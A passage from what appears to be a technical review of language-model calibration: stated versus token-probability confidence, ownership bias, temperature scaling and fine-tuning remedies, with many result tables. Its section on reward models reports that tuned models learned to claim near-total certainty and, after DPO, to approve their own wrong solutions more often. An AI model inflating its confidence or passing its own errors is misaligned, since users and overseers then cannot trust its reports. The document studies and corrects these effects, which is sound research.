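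Distinguishing the other two explanations would require controlling how the replies in each preference pair differ. Researchers could start from a well-calibrated SFT model and run DPO on pairs of chat replies that give the same answer in different styles. If collapse spreads by itself, the option probabilities should still become sharper. If the damage comes from mixing answers with format, the probabilities should stay about the same. In that case, a second run on pairs with different answers in the same style should sharpen them. Measuring the letter probabilities after a prefilled phrase would keep changes in the model's opening words from affecting the result.

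The Format and Choice schemes are a small version of this experiment, and their results favour the second explanation. But they used SFT, with a single bracket as a substitute for style. None of these studies ran the experiment with preference pairs made of real chat replies.

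## Are stated confidences better than option probabilities?

If a tuned model's letter probabilities are unreliable, an alternative is to ask the model how sure it is, and it might reply "85%" or "very likely". This needs no access to logits, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that users rely on this kind of confidence in practice.

Tian and colleagues made the best-known case for asking models to state their confidence. They found that stated confidence often had about half the expected calibration error of the models' own probabilities, but their questions had no answer options. In later tests with options, stated confidence has mostly been no better calibrated than token probabilities, and sometimes much worse.

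### Asking for a guess and a probability

Tian and colleagues tested five RLHF-trained models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and the chat version of Llama 2 70B. The questions came from TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (science exams) and TruthfulQA. The simplest prompt asked for the model's best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess was correct. Other prompts asked for two or four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers scored the guess with the highest probability.

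For comparison, they used the sampling estimate described earlier, the share of ten answers that agreed with the most common one. These are the ECEs on SciQ:

| Model | Ten samples | One guess | Two guesses | Four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.132 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.207 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.134 | 0.048 |
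| Llama 2 70B | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.153 | 0.105 |

Asking for a single guess made little difference on SciQ, and both Claude models did worse than with sampling. Asking for several guesses produced the large improvement. On TriviaQA, one guess reduced GPT-3.5's ECE from 0.140 to 0.068, and four guesses reduced it only slightly further, to 0.054. On TruthfulQA, its ECE fell from 0.451 to 0.389 with one guess and to 0.203 with four.

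Small changes to the prompt greatly affected calibration. When GPT-3.5 gave one guess first and its probability in a second message, its ECE on SciQ was 0.340, worse than sampling. Reasoning step by step before the guess gave an ECE of 0.323. Asking the model whether its own answer was true, and counting how often it agreed, gave 0.312.

Tian and colleagues also let the models choose a phrase from a list that ran from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". They first converted the phrases to probabilities using a survey of 123 people, which gave GPT-3.5 an ECE of 0.166 on SciQ. Replacing the survey's values with each phrase's measured accuracy on other questions lowered the ECE to 0.064. The second figure isn't a fair comparison with the others, because the adjustment relies on knowing the correct answers to those other questions.

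Tian and colleagues compare the benefit of asking for extra guesses to a finding in psychology, that people become less overconfident when they consider how they might be wrong. A simpler explanation is that the probabilities of the guesses have to add up to 100%, so extra guesses lower the top one. A model that wrote 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 for every question would be perfectly calibrated on any test where its first guess was right 60% of the time, even though its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers.

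The results at least partly fit the more mundane explanation. The researchers' second measure was accuracy on the most confident answers. On SciQ, four guesses scored higher than ten samples only for GPT-3.5 (0.763 versus 0.752). They scored slightly lower for GPT-4 and clearly lower for the other three models, including Claude 1 (0.667 versus 0.786), though lower overall accuracy may explain some of that difference.

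### What the ten samples measured

None of these figures involves the probability of an answer letter. SciQ is a multiple-choice dataset, but Tian and colleagues left the options out.

The share of ten samples that give the most common answer is a rough estimate of a model's confidence. It can only be a multiple of 10%, and it is too high when the model is very unsure. If ten answers are equally likely, the most common one will usually appear two or three times in ten samples, so the estimate will be 20% or 30% instead of 10%. This probably had little effect on the results, since taking 20 samples from GPT-3.5 did not meaningfully improve its calibration.

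Another problem is that the comparison probably made the Claude models' underlying probabilities look more overconfident than they were. Tian and colleagues sampled these models with the default setting, which keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 70%. If the first word of one answer has a probability of at least 70%, the sampler picks that word every time, and ten samples make the model look certain.

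The advantage has not held in newer models. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) tested the several-guesses prompt on four small open models with TriviaQA, and on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with SimpleQA, a set of harder factual questions. The prompt had a higher ECE than repeated sampling for five of the six models. For Gemini, its ECE was 0.535, compared with 0.170 for sampling and 0.098 for the probability of the answer's tokens.

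In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) used the single-guess prompt from Tian and colleagues on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Across four datasets, stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.433, compared with about 0.30 for the probability of the answer's tokens.

They also show that such comparisons can depend on the prompt used to measure token probability. They kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The answers' average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them. The AUROC of the token probabilities, which measures how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.568 to 0.757. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.702 throughout, so the choice of prompt decided which measure looked better. When the models saw options and answered with a letter, the choice of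 prompt mattered much less and never changed which measure had the higher AUROC.

### Stated confidence on multiple-choice questions

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested stated confidence on MMLU with the same six open-weight models whose letter probabilities they had measured. Stated percentages were worse calibrated than letter probabilities for all six models. For Llama 3.1 8B with its chat template, the ECE was 0.513 for stated percentages and 0.167 for letter probabilities.

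The two figures measure different things, however. The researchers proposed A, B, C and D in turn and asked for the model's confidence in each, not only in the answer it had chosen. They counted all four ratings, although three of the answers are always wrong.

This makes a high ECE almost inevitable. Exactly a quarter of the rated answers are correct, so a calibrated model's ratings would average 25%. Letter probabilities always meet this condition because they sum to 100% on each question. The stated percentages summed to about 315% per question, or 79% per option. ECE cannot be lower than the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy, here 54 points. The six models' average ECE was 0.608, so this gap accounts for nearly nine tenths of it.

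A model can look badly or fairly well calibrated depending on whether the test counts every option or just the model's chosen answer. Suppose a model states 79% confidence in every option and gets 73% of questions right, roughly the tuned models' average accuracy. Its ECE is 0.54 if all four options count but 0.06 if only its chosen answers do.

To get each percentage, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored every number from 0 to 100, corrected for how likely each number was without the question, and took the highest-scoring one. The models did not write these percentages freely either, so a user who simply asked for a percentage might see a different number.

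Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute separate ratings summing to more than 100% to suggestibility, meaning that when a model knows little about a subject, it becomes more confident in a claim just because the claim appears in the prompt. For example, a model that has never encountered a certain actor might give 60% to a birth year of 1980 and, asked separately, 60% to 1990. In their tests with Qwen3 8B, the average total over ten candidate answers was higher on questions the model got wrong.

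They correct the ratings by collecting one for each of several rival answers and dividing the chosen answer's rating by the total, with adjustments for rivals that overlap. In their tests, the rating was the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. The division reduced ECE from 0.547 to 0.164 for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA and from 0.387 to 0.084 for Qwen3 1.7B on TriviaQA. Nobody has applied it to the MMLU ratings, but it would remove the excess in their average.

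Stated confidence mostly still does worse than option probabilities when researchers ask only about the chosen answer, though the evidence is thinner. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) used MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark with ten options per question. Stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above token confidence on the same questions. This was a severe test, since the models got only 16% to 29% of the questions right.

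*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities on AfriMMLU, which translates MMLU questions into African languages. The two ECEs were about equal in English. The gap in the African languages remained when both prompts led to the same answer.

Asking about every option probably explains most of the gap's size on MMLU, but not its direction. The large advantage that Tian and colleagues reported did not appear in any test where only the chosen answer was rated.

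### A number that hardly moves

Stated confidence often stays about the same whether the questions are easy or hard. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Xiong and colleagues that most stated confidences fall between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five.

Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, provides a useful test of this. He put SimpleQA questions to six models, first without options and then with four:

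| Model | Accuracy, no options | ECE, no options | Accuracy, four options | ECE, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 0.450 | 73% | 0.037 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20% | 0.612 | 65% | 0.165 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 0.810 | 44% | 0.361 |

Options greatly improved calibration, and GPT-4o's ECE with options is as good as a base model's. This was mainly because options made the questions easier, which raised accuracy towards the confidence of about 80% that the models already stated. If a model is overconfident at nearly every level, its average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its ECE. That sum is 0.80 without options and 0.77 with them for GPT-4o, 0.82 both times for GPT-4 Turbo, and 0.86 and 0.80 for Llama 3 8B. Stated confidence therefore barely changed, while accuracy at least doubled for each model.

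This would explain much of the disagreement between studies, since a model that habitually says 80% gets a low ECE on an easy test and a very high one on MMLU-Pro. But Tian and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did adjust somewhat, choosing less confident phrases on TruthfulQA than on the other two datasets, though not by enough to match their accuracy.

### Ownership bias

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also varied who appeared to have given the answer. In one version, the proposed letter was in the assistant's turn, as if the model had already replied. In the other, the user's message contained both the question and the letter. They asked for confidence in three ways, and the average ECEs over six models were:

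| How the model gave its confidence | Base model | Tuned, shown as its own answer | Tuned, shown as the user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| One of seven phrases | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 |
| Probability of the word "true" | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |

The tuned models were more confident in an answer shown as their own. The difference was 18 points when confidence was given as a percentage, 27 when it was given as a phrase, and 16 when it was measured by the probability of "true". The researchers call this ownership bias. They also found it on mathematics problems, TruthfulQA and MMLU without options, and in GPT-5.2, where the differences were 11, 22 and 8 points. This is surprising because chat models are known for agreeing with their users. The researchers suggest that an answer in the model's own turn acts as evidence that the model had good reason to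 give it.

The bias depends more on labelling an answer as the model's own than on whether the model chose it. The researchers inserted every letter in turn, so the model would not have chosen most of the answers labelled as its own. The wording also changed along with the speaker: one prompt asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", which may explain some of the difference.

Kim and Kang tested the effect of authorship more directly by giving models an answer without indicating who had written it. When a model had got a question wrong, its confidence in its own answer was only 4.4 points higher than in another model's wrong answer. The models and questions were different, but this suggests that the label matters more than whether the model actually produced the answer.

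Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence. This takes no extra effort and lowered the average ECE with all three methods. The percentages were still not trustworthy, since they averaged about 61% per option when only 25% of the options were correct.

### Why would preference tuning raise stated confidence?

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, propose that models overstate their confidence because reward models give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, regardless of quality. This would be a more direct cause than the sharpening described in earlier sections, which acts on the probabilities of whole responses and does not by itself favour those that claim certainty.

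They tested this with RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. They added a line to each response stating a confidence out of ten, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), and an instruction explaining the scale. They gave a reward model two copies of the same response that differed only in this number. It consistently scored the copy with the higher number higher, even when the response was the worse of its pair. When they gave the better response a low number and the worse response a high one, the reward model scored the worse response higher much more often than before. A DPO model, whose probabilities imply a reward for each response, had the same bias.

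Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked to human ratings for the origin of such a bias. They gave a public reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening of a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that stressed certainty scored 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" scored −1.86.

The preference data used to train that reward model had a similar but weak pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the responses that raters rejected and 4.5% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected responses, so the raters seem to have disliked hedging rather than liked certainty.

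Removing hedges is enough to make a model seem sure. In a further experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that stressed certainty. The wording of a model's answer is still a weak indicator of whether the answer is correct. Across nine models on MMLU, 47% of confidently worded answers were wrong, compared with 68% of hedged answers.

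The reward model's bias can only affect stated numbers if the training prompts ask for them, and ordinary ones rarely do. Leng and colleagues tested both cases, using PPO on a Llama 3 8B model that had been through SFT. These are the results on CommonsenseQA when the model answered directly:

| Training | Error rate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.282 | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.236 | 0.173 | 0.582 |
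| PPO with some prompts asking for confidence | 0.225 | 0.222 | 0.511 |
| The same, with a retrained reward model | 0.229 | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| The same, with an adjusted reward | 0.230 | 0.046 | 0.584 |

The third row is the best evidence for the mechanism. When a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score, ECE rose almost to the error rate, which means the model claimed near-total certainty on every question. ECE was at least 98% of the error rate on all six of their datasets.

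Ordinary PPO had a much smaller effect. Leng and colleagues write that it made calibration worse than SFT alone, but for this model ECE fell on four of the six datasets. ECE fell because accuracy rose, since it stayed at about 73% of the error rate on CommonsenseQA. But they did find that publicly released models stated higher confidence after PPO or DPO. How much the bias affects a normal chat model therefore probably depends on how often its preference training includes statements of confidence.

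### Rewarding the right level of confidence

The remedies in the last two rows of the table work on the reward. The first retrains the reward model on copies of the same response with high and low confidence. If R is the reward and σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), the loss for each pair of responses is

−ln σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − ln σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

The loss falls when the reward model gives higher scores to high confidence on the response that raters chose and to low confidence on the one they rejected. The loss doesn't require an answer key because it uses the raters' choice as a proxy for correctness.

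The second remedy leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence statement from a response, scores what is left as r, and compares r with a running average m of recent scores. If s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

r + 2 × (r − m) × (s − 0.5)

A response that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if the model stated 90% and loses 0.8 if it stated 10%. For a response one point below average, the signs reverse.

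This formula has a weakness that Leng and colleagues do not discuss. The reward is linear in s, like the improper penalty described earlier, so training that reached the optimum would produce only extreme claims. The model would state 100% whenever it expected to score even slightly above average, and 0% whenever it expected to score slightly below.

ECE on CommonsenseQA fell to 0.046, so it evidently did not reach it. But AUROC was 0.584, almost the same as after ordinary PPO. The model had learned to state lower confidences, closer to its average accuracy, without getting better at telling its right answers from wrong ones. Neither remedy noticeably reduced the quality of the model's chat replies on a standard test.

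Leng and colleagues also added the two terms of the retraining loss to DPO. For a Mistral 7B model, ECE on CommonsenseQA fell from 0.177 to 0.051, while ordinary DPO on the same extra data reduced it only to 0.116. AUROC rose from 0.574 to 0.617, so the stated confidences became somewhat more informative. On SciQ, however, ECE rose slightly, from 0.085 to 0.097. They measured only stated confidence in these experiments, so it is unknown whether the remedies change the probabilities of answer letters.

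### Do tuned models notice their own mistakes?

A model can also express confidence by approving or rejecting its own answer. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve school mathematics problems and then check each solution, ending with a verdict of "pass" or "fail". They used DPO to train one copy of the model to prefer correct solutions and another to prefer correct verdicts.

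| Version | Accuracy | Own errors flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 83.1% | 67.8% | 13.4% |
| DPO on solutions | 86.6% | 44.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO on verdicts | 83.6% | 46.3% | 4.3% |

Both versions became much less likely to flag their own errors, even the one whose training rewarded accurate checking. That version also flagged far fewer correct answers as wrong, so it had mostly become more likely to approve any solution. The version trained on solutions, however, lost some ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

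The samples were small: the percentages imply that the original model flagged 40 of 59 errors and the version trained on solutions flagged 21 of 47. The true fall could be anywhere from about 5 to 42 percentage points. The original model had also already been preference-tuned, and the new pairs contrasted right and wrong work rather than responses that people had rated. The experiment is therefore evidence that DPO can make a model more likely to approve its own mistakes, but not that training on ratings of chat replies has this effect.

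## Can a single temperature undo the overconfidence?

A single temperature can often undo most of the overconfidence, provided it is fitted on questions like those the model will face. Temperature scaling leaves the model's weights unchanged and divides every logit by one number, T. Of the remedies, it needs the least compute and is the hardest to beat on familiar questions, but it cannot distinguish answers that deserve high confidence from those that don't.

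### Fitting the temperature

A researcher chooses T by finding the value that gives the lowest average log loss on questions that the model has not trained on and whose answers are known. The final test uses different questions.

Suppose a model gives its top option 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each. The top option's odds against any other are 97 to 1, a logit gap of 4.57. At T = 2.5 the gap shrinks to 1.83 and the odds to 6.2 to 1, so the probabilities become about 0.68 for the top option and 0.11 for each of the others. The top option stays the same at any temperature, so accuracy is unchanged.

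If this model gives the same four probabilities on every question but is right only 70% of the time, its log loss depends on T as follows:

| T | Top option | Each other option | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 1.403 |
| 2.35 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.940 |
| 2.5 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.942 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 1.064 |

The best temperature is 2.35, where confidence equals accuracy. In general, the slope of the loss is zero when the average logit of the correct answers equals the average logit of all the options, with each option weighted by its rescaled probability. In this example, both are 0.7 × 4.57, or 3.2. This condition constrains only an average over all the questions, so it does not ensure that the model is calibrated at every level of confidence. How well a single temperature works therefore has to be tested by experiment.

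### An RLHF model at T = 2.5

Kadavath and colleagues tested a single temperature in what they call a quick experiment. They had found the base models well calibrated, but a model that Anthropic had trained from them by RLHF to be helpful and harmless looked badly miscalibrated. They then divided its logits by 2.5 on three different evaluations, and all three calibration curves moved most of the way back to the diagonal. They published only the curves, with no ECEs.

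They had expected the miscalibration, because reinforcement learning tends to sharpen a model's predictions. On a gender-bias test in an earlier Anthropic study, RLHF models had scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. Both findings fit the earlier derivation, in which a small β acts like a low temperature. But Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning "might distort calibration in ways that cannot be remedied in this way".

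If RLHF had only multiplied every logit by 2.5, dividing by 2.5 would restore the original probabilities exactly. The repair therefore suggests, but does not establish, that RLHF changed only the scale and preserved the model's relative uncertainty, meaning which questions it was less confident about and which wrong options it gave more probability. The invented model in the table above is perfectly calibrated at T = 2.35, yet it has the same confidence in every answer and so has no relative uncertainty to preserve. A better test would compare the rescaled model with an earlier version, using a measure that also rewards separating right answers from wrong ones.

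### Using the base model instead of an answer key

Such a comparison exists in work on how to fit T without correct answers. Fitting T normally requires them, and they are expensive in fields like medicine. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use the base model's option probabilities instead. Since the base model is usually well calibrated, they choose the T that minimises the KL divergence between the tuned model's probabilities and the base model's.

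Applying this to every question made tuned models underconfident. The cause is the questions on which the two models choose different answers. Suppose the tuned model has logits of 4 for A and 0 for the other three options, while the base model gives A only 10%. No temperature can bring A below 25%, so the closest match is a T of infinity. A few such questions can pull the overall T far too high. The base model's low probability for A is also a poor guide to whether the tuned model is right, because post-training usually improves accuracy.

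Luo and colleagues therefore fit T only on questions where the two models agree. On MMLU, with a separate T for each subject, this lowered the average ECE of the tuned Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086. Fitting T with correct answers lowered it only to 0.097. Both methods used MMLU's validation questions, about 27 per subject. With so few questions, the method without answers may have done better because a full set of base-model probabilities carries more information per question than a single correct letter. On MedMCQA, a much larger set of medical entrance exam questions, the two methods were about equal. Llama 3 70B's ECE fell from 0.198 to 0.035 without answers and 0.036 with them.

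The reference can be a model other than the tuned model's own base. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's base model, so Luo and colleagues used three small open base models instead. GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA fell from 0.212 to between 0.070 and 0.080, depending on the reference. The best-calibrated reference gave the lowest ECE, so the method carries over some of the reference's own errors.

Discarding every question on which the base and tuned models disagree is too cautious. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) put these questions back gradually and found that ECE was lowest with roughly half of them included. It then gave each question a weight, which is high if the base model gives the tuned model's answer nearly as much probability as its own, and if several other base models do too. Averaged over 12 tuned models on MedMCQA, ECE was 0.319 without correction, 0.067 with the agreement-only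 method and 0.051 with the weights. On mathematics problems, the averages for seven models were 0.264, 0.078 and 0.057. Two models from the Yi family were still above 0.10 on MedMCQA after the correction, so a single temperature does not correct every model equally well.

*SupportCal* also corrects a detail in the theory. The best T for a question is infinite exactly when the average of the tuned model's logits, weighted by the base model's probabilities, is no higher than their plain average. Luo and colleagues state that it is infinite whenever the base model gives the tuned model's answer less than an even share, such as 25% with four options, but it can be finite in such cases. For example, if the tuned model's logits are 3 for A, 2.9 for B and 0 for C and D, and the base model gives B nearly 80%, the best T is finite because the tuned model already ranks B far above C and D.

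### Was only the scale lost?

Luo and colleagues applied their method to three successive versions of the Allen Institute's Tulu 3 model, which is based on Llama 3.1 8B. These are the results on MedMCQA:

| Version | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.251 | 0.054 | 0.282 | 0.212 |
| SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.252 | 0.060 | 0.282 | 0.212 |

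The uncorrected figures add to the limited evidence on how much preference tuning contributes to overconfidence. The model was already overconfident after SFT. DPO then raised its ECE on lettered questions by 10 percentage points, and the last training stage added almost nothing. So, at least on these questions, it matters little whether Xiao and colleagues tested the DPO version or the final one.

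The corrected Brier scores are the best available evidence that DPO changed mainly the scale. DPO made the score much worse, but after one temperature adjustment the DPO model scored the same as the SFT model. If DPO had blurred the difference between questions the model could answer and questions it couldn't, rescaling would not have recovered the loss. A gain in accuracy, which the Brier score also rewards, could still hide a small amount of blurring. The result also comes from only one model family on one benchmark.

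Post-training as a whole changes more than the scale of the logits. If it only rescaled them, a tuned model would always choose the same answer as its base model. *SupportCal* reports that the tuned and base models chose different answers on a median of 29% of MedMCQA questions and 47% of the mathematics problems across its models. Some of these changes are corrections, since tuned models tend to be more accurate. Others may not be, and adjusting the temperature cannot reverse them.

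### A temperature fitted on the wrong questions

Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, measured how well a temperature carries over from one exam subject to another. They used the chat version of Llama 2 7B and the 57 subjects of MMLU, and averaged the ECE over subjects:

| Source of the temperature | Mean ECE |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.260 |
| Answers from the other 56 subjects | 0.119 |
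| Predicted for the subject without its answers | 0.078 |
| Answers from the subject itself | 0.062 |

A borrowed temperature removed more than half of the error but left about twice as much error as the subject's own temperature did. The last row is a best case because it uses all the subject's labelled questions, including those in the test. With only about 250 test questions per subject on average, chance alone would produce an ECE of roughly 0.05, so there was little error left to remove.

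The third row is the method the paper is named after. A small network uses the language model's internal features to predict a temperature for each question, and the average of these predictions becomes the temperature for the whole subject. The network is trained on other subjects with known answers, but needs only the questions from a new one. It improved calibration on all 57 subjects, and the temperatures it predicted for the 7B model also improved calibration in the 13B and 70B versions. Fitting the temperature to known answers from the subject itself worked better only when there were at least about 30 of them.

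The loss is greater when T is fitted on a different kind of text. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four tuned models on a mixture of four multiple-choice benchmarks. They fitted T either on questions from the same mixture or on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses. The uncorrected ECEs below are from the Alpaca test, but each model's accuracy was the same in both tests.

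| Model | No correction | T from exam questions | T from Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu 3) | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

A single temperature fitted on questions matching the test set brought every model's calibration error below 0.06, which is as good as most base models. Fitting the temperature on Alpaca instead made two of the four models worse calibrated than they were with no correction.

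*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) offers a likely reason. Most tokens in a chat response are routine words, and few carry a fact or an answer, so a temperature fitted on the whole response mostly reflects the routine ones. In the paper's test, a temperature fitted on instruction data reduced the MMLU ECE of the Llama 2 7B chat model only from 0.298 to 0.270.

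A temperature of T = 2.5 worked on three evaluations at Anthropic, which shows that a temperature can transfer between evaluations, but not that it usually will. A developer could reasonably fit one for a medical exam tool, but a general chatbot has no fixed set of questions to fit it on.

### Easy and hard questions

A single temperature also applies the same adjustment to every question in a test. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the earlier model, which gives its top option 0.97 every time and is right 70% of the time, gets 95% of the easy ones right and 45% of the hard ones. At T = 2.35, its confidence is 0.70 on all of them. ECE is now zero because the two groups share a bin, but the model is 25 points underconfident on the easy questions and 25 points overconfident on the hard ones. Before scaling, it was only 2 points overconfident on the easy ones.

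Real models' confidence varies from question to question, but T can do little to improve how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. With two options, changing T never changes which of two questions has the higher confidence, though with four it occasionally does. For example, suppose one question has probabilities of 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, and another has 0.52, 0.46, 0.01 and 0.01. At T = 2.5, the top probabilities become 0.36 and 0.42, so the order reverses. These reversals depend on how the remaining probability is spread, not on new information about which answers are right, so a poor AUROC will generally stay poor.

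This limits the correction's usefulness. Luo and colleagues kept only answers whose confidence passed a cut-off, which they varied from 0.55 to 0.95. Scaling raised the accuracy of the remaining answers at every cut-off, but mostly because fewer answers passed. Someone who wanted the 100 most trustworthy answers would get nearly the same 100 with or without scaling. The benefit is that, after scaling, an answer with a confidence of 0.9 has roughly a 90% chance of being correct.

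Xie, Chen and colleagues try to get past this limit with adaptive temperature scaling, which gives each token position its own temperature. They add a layer to the finished model that uses the model's internal state to compute a number for rescaling the logits at each position. Two questions can therefore receive different corrections, but the top token at each position stays the same because all the logits there share one temperature.

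The layer learns from Alpaca instructions with responses by GPT-4, using an unusual loss. Where the model's top token is correct, the loss is ordinary log loss. Where it is wrong, the target is an equal probability for every token in the vocabulary, which pushes the temperature up. The resulting ECEs on MMLU were:

| Chat model | No correction | Single T | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
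| Llama 2 13B | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |

The adaptive version is clearly better, and it transferred from chat data to exam questions much better than the single T did. But the benefit of having many temperatures is smaller than the table suggests, because the single T was trained with ordinary log loss and the adaptive layer with a special loss. When the researchers trained the adaptive layer with log loss, ECE for Llama 2 7B was 0.226, so the special loss accounts for more of the improvement than the extra temperatures do. They did not try the special loss with a single T.

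Shen and colleagues' network predicts a temperature for every question. They found that using each prediction directly gave slightly but consistently higher error than averaging the predictions over the subject. The individual predictions are probably noisy, and averaging cancels some of the noise. It is therefore uncertain whether adapting the temperature to each question helps, though there is good evidence that adapting it to the subject does.

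With either approach, a weak model's confidence remains a poor guide to whether its answers are right. Llama 2 7B got 47.4% of the MMLU questions right in the test of adaptive temperatures. Assigning a confidence of 0.474 to every answer would give a Brier score of 0.249. The model scored 0.313 without correction, 0.295 with a single T and 0.227 with adaptive temperatures. It therefore did worse than the constant forecast with a single T, and only a little better than it with adaptive temperatures. Qwen 7B did considerably better, scoring 0.190 against 0.245 for the equivalent constant forecast.

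### More flexible corrections

Other post-hoc methods adjust a finished model's output with more than one parameter. Vector scaling gives each option letter its own multiplier, and matrix scaling lets every logit affect every other. Luo and colleagues tried both on Qwen2.5 72B with their label-free method. On MedMCQA, where the uncorrected ECE was about 0.22, vector scaling reduced it to 0.041 and matrix scaling to 0.044, but a single temperature did slightly better, at 0.039. Vector and matrix scaling can also change the model's answers, which a temperature cannot.

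Some methods adjust only the confidence figure. Platt scaling passes it through an S-shaped curve, beta calibration uses a related but more flexible curve, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, compared these three with temperature scaling on the tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a recent model that was still overconfident after post-training. They fitted each method on separate questions and tested it on MMLU and on 684 questions from TruthfulQA, using the probabilities of the answer letters. All four methods substantially reduced calibration error and left accuracy unchanged.

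Nikas and colleagues also applied the same four corrections to versions of the model they had fine-tuned on 5,000 exam questions. The fine-tuned versions often still scored higher than the original on a measure that combines calibration with how useful the confidence is for deciding whether to trust an answer. Six smaller models, with 4 billion to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Since both versions had received the best available rescaling, the remaining advantage must come from something rescaling can't supply, such as better separation of right answers from wrong ones.

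## Does further training on labelled questions restore calibration?

Further training can remove most of a model's overconfidence on questions like those it trains on, if the training is light. After light training on 3,000 exam questions, four overconfident models had ECEs between 0.024 and 0.065, about the same as with a well-fitted temperature. Heavier training on similar questions left the same models with ECEs near 0.24.

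Training on labelled questions can lower a model's log loss in two ways, which affect calibration in opposite directions. The model can become less confident, which is how a fitted temperature lowers the loss, or it can memorise the answers. Confidence near 100% is justified on memorised questions and brings their loss close to zero, but it is too high for new questions.

### How calibration-aware fine-tuning works

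Xiao and colleagues designed calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) for models that have already been through preference tuning, since outside users often have only the finished model. It combines two losses. The answer loss is the log loss on the correct letter y, given the question and its options x:

−log π(y | x)

The calibration loss is the mean squared difference between the model's option probabilities and a set of target probabilities. Its weight is λ.

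An answer key gives one correct letter per question and no probabilities, so the researchers have to estimate the target probabilities. Before each pass over the training questions, they group the questions by the model's confidence, as in a reliability diagram, and calculate the share of correct answers in each group. That share becomes the target for the model's top option on every question in the group. They split the remaining probability among the other options, keeping their existing order.

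Suppose a model assigns option D a probability of 0.84 and the other options 0.10, 0.04 and 0.02. If only 60% of its answers with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 are correct, the target for D is 0.60. By the paper's formula, the other three targets are about 0.15, 0.14 and 0.11.

Xiao and colleagues found that the calibration loss made little difference, so they left it out of their published CFT results by setting λ to zero. CFT as they tested it is therefore ordinary SFT on answer letters. The 3,000 training questions came from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA (elementary science questions). The models made five passes over them with a learning rate of 0.000005, which keeps each change to the weights very small.

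### Results for four models

The researchers tested each model on 2,000 other questions from the same three benchmarks, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that they left out of the training. The table gives top-answer ECEs:

| Model | Same benchmarks, untreated | Temperature | CFT | ARC-Challenge, untreated | Temperature | CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu 3) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
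| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
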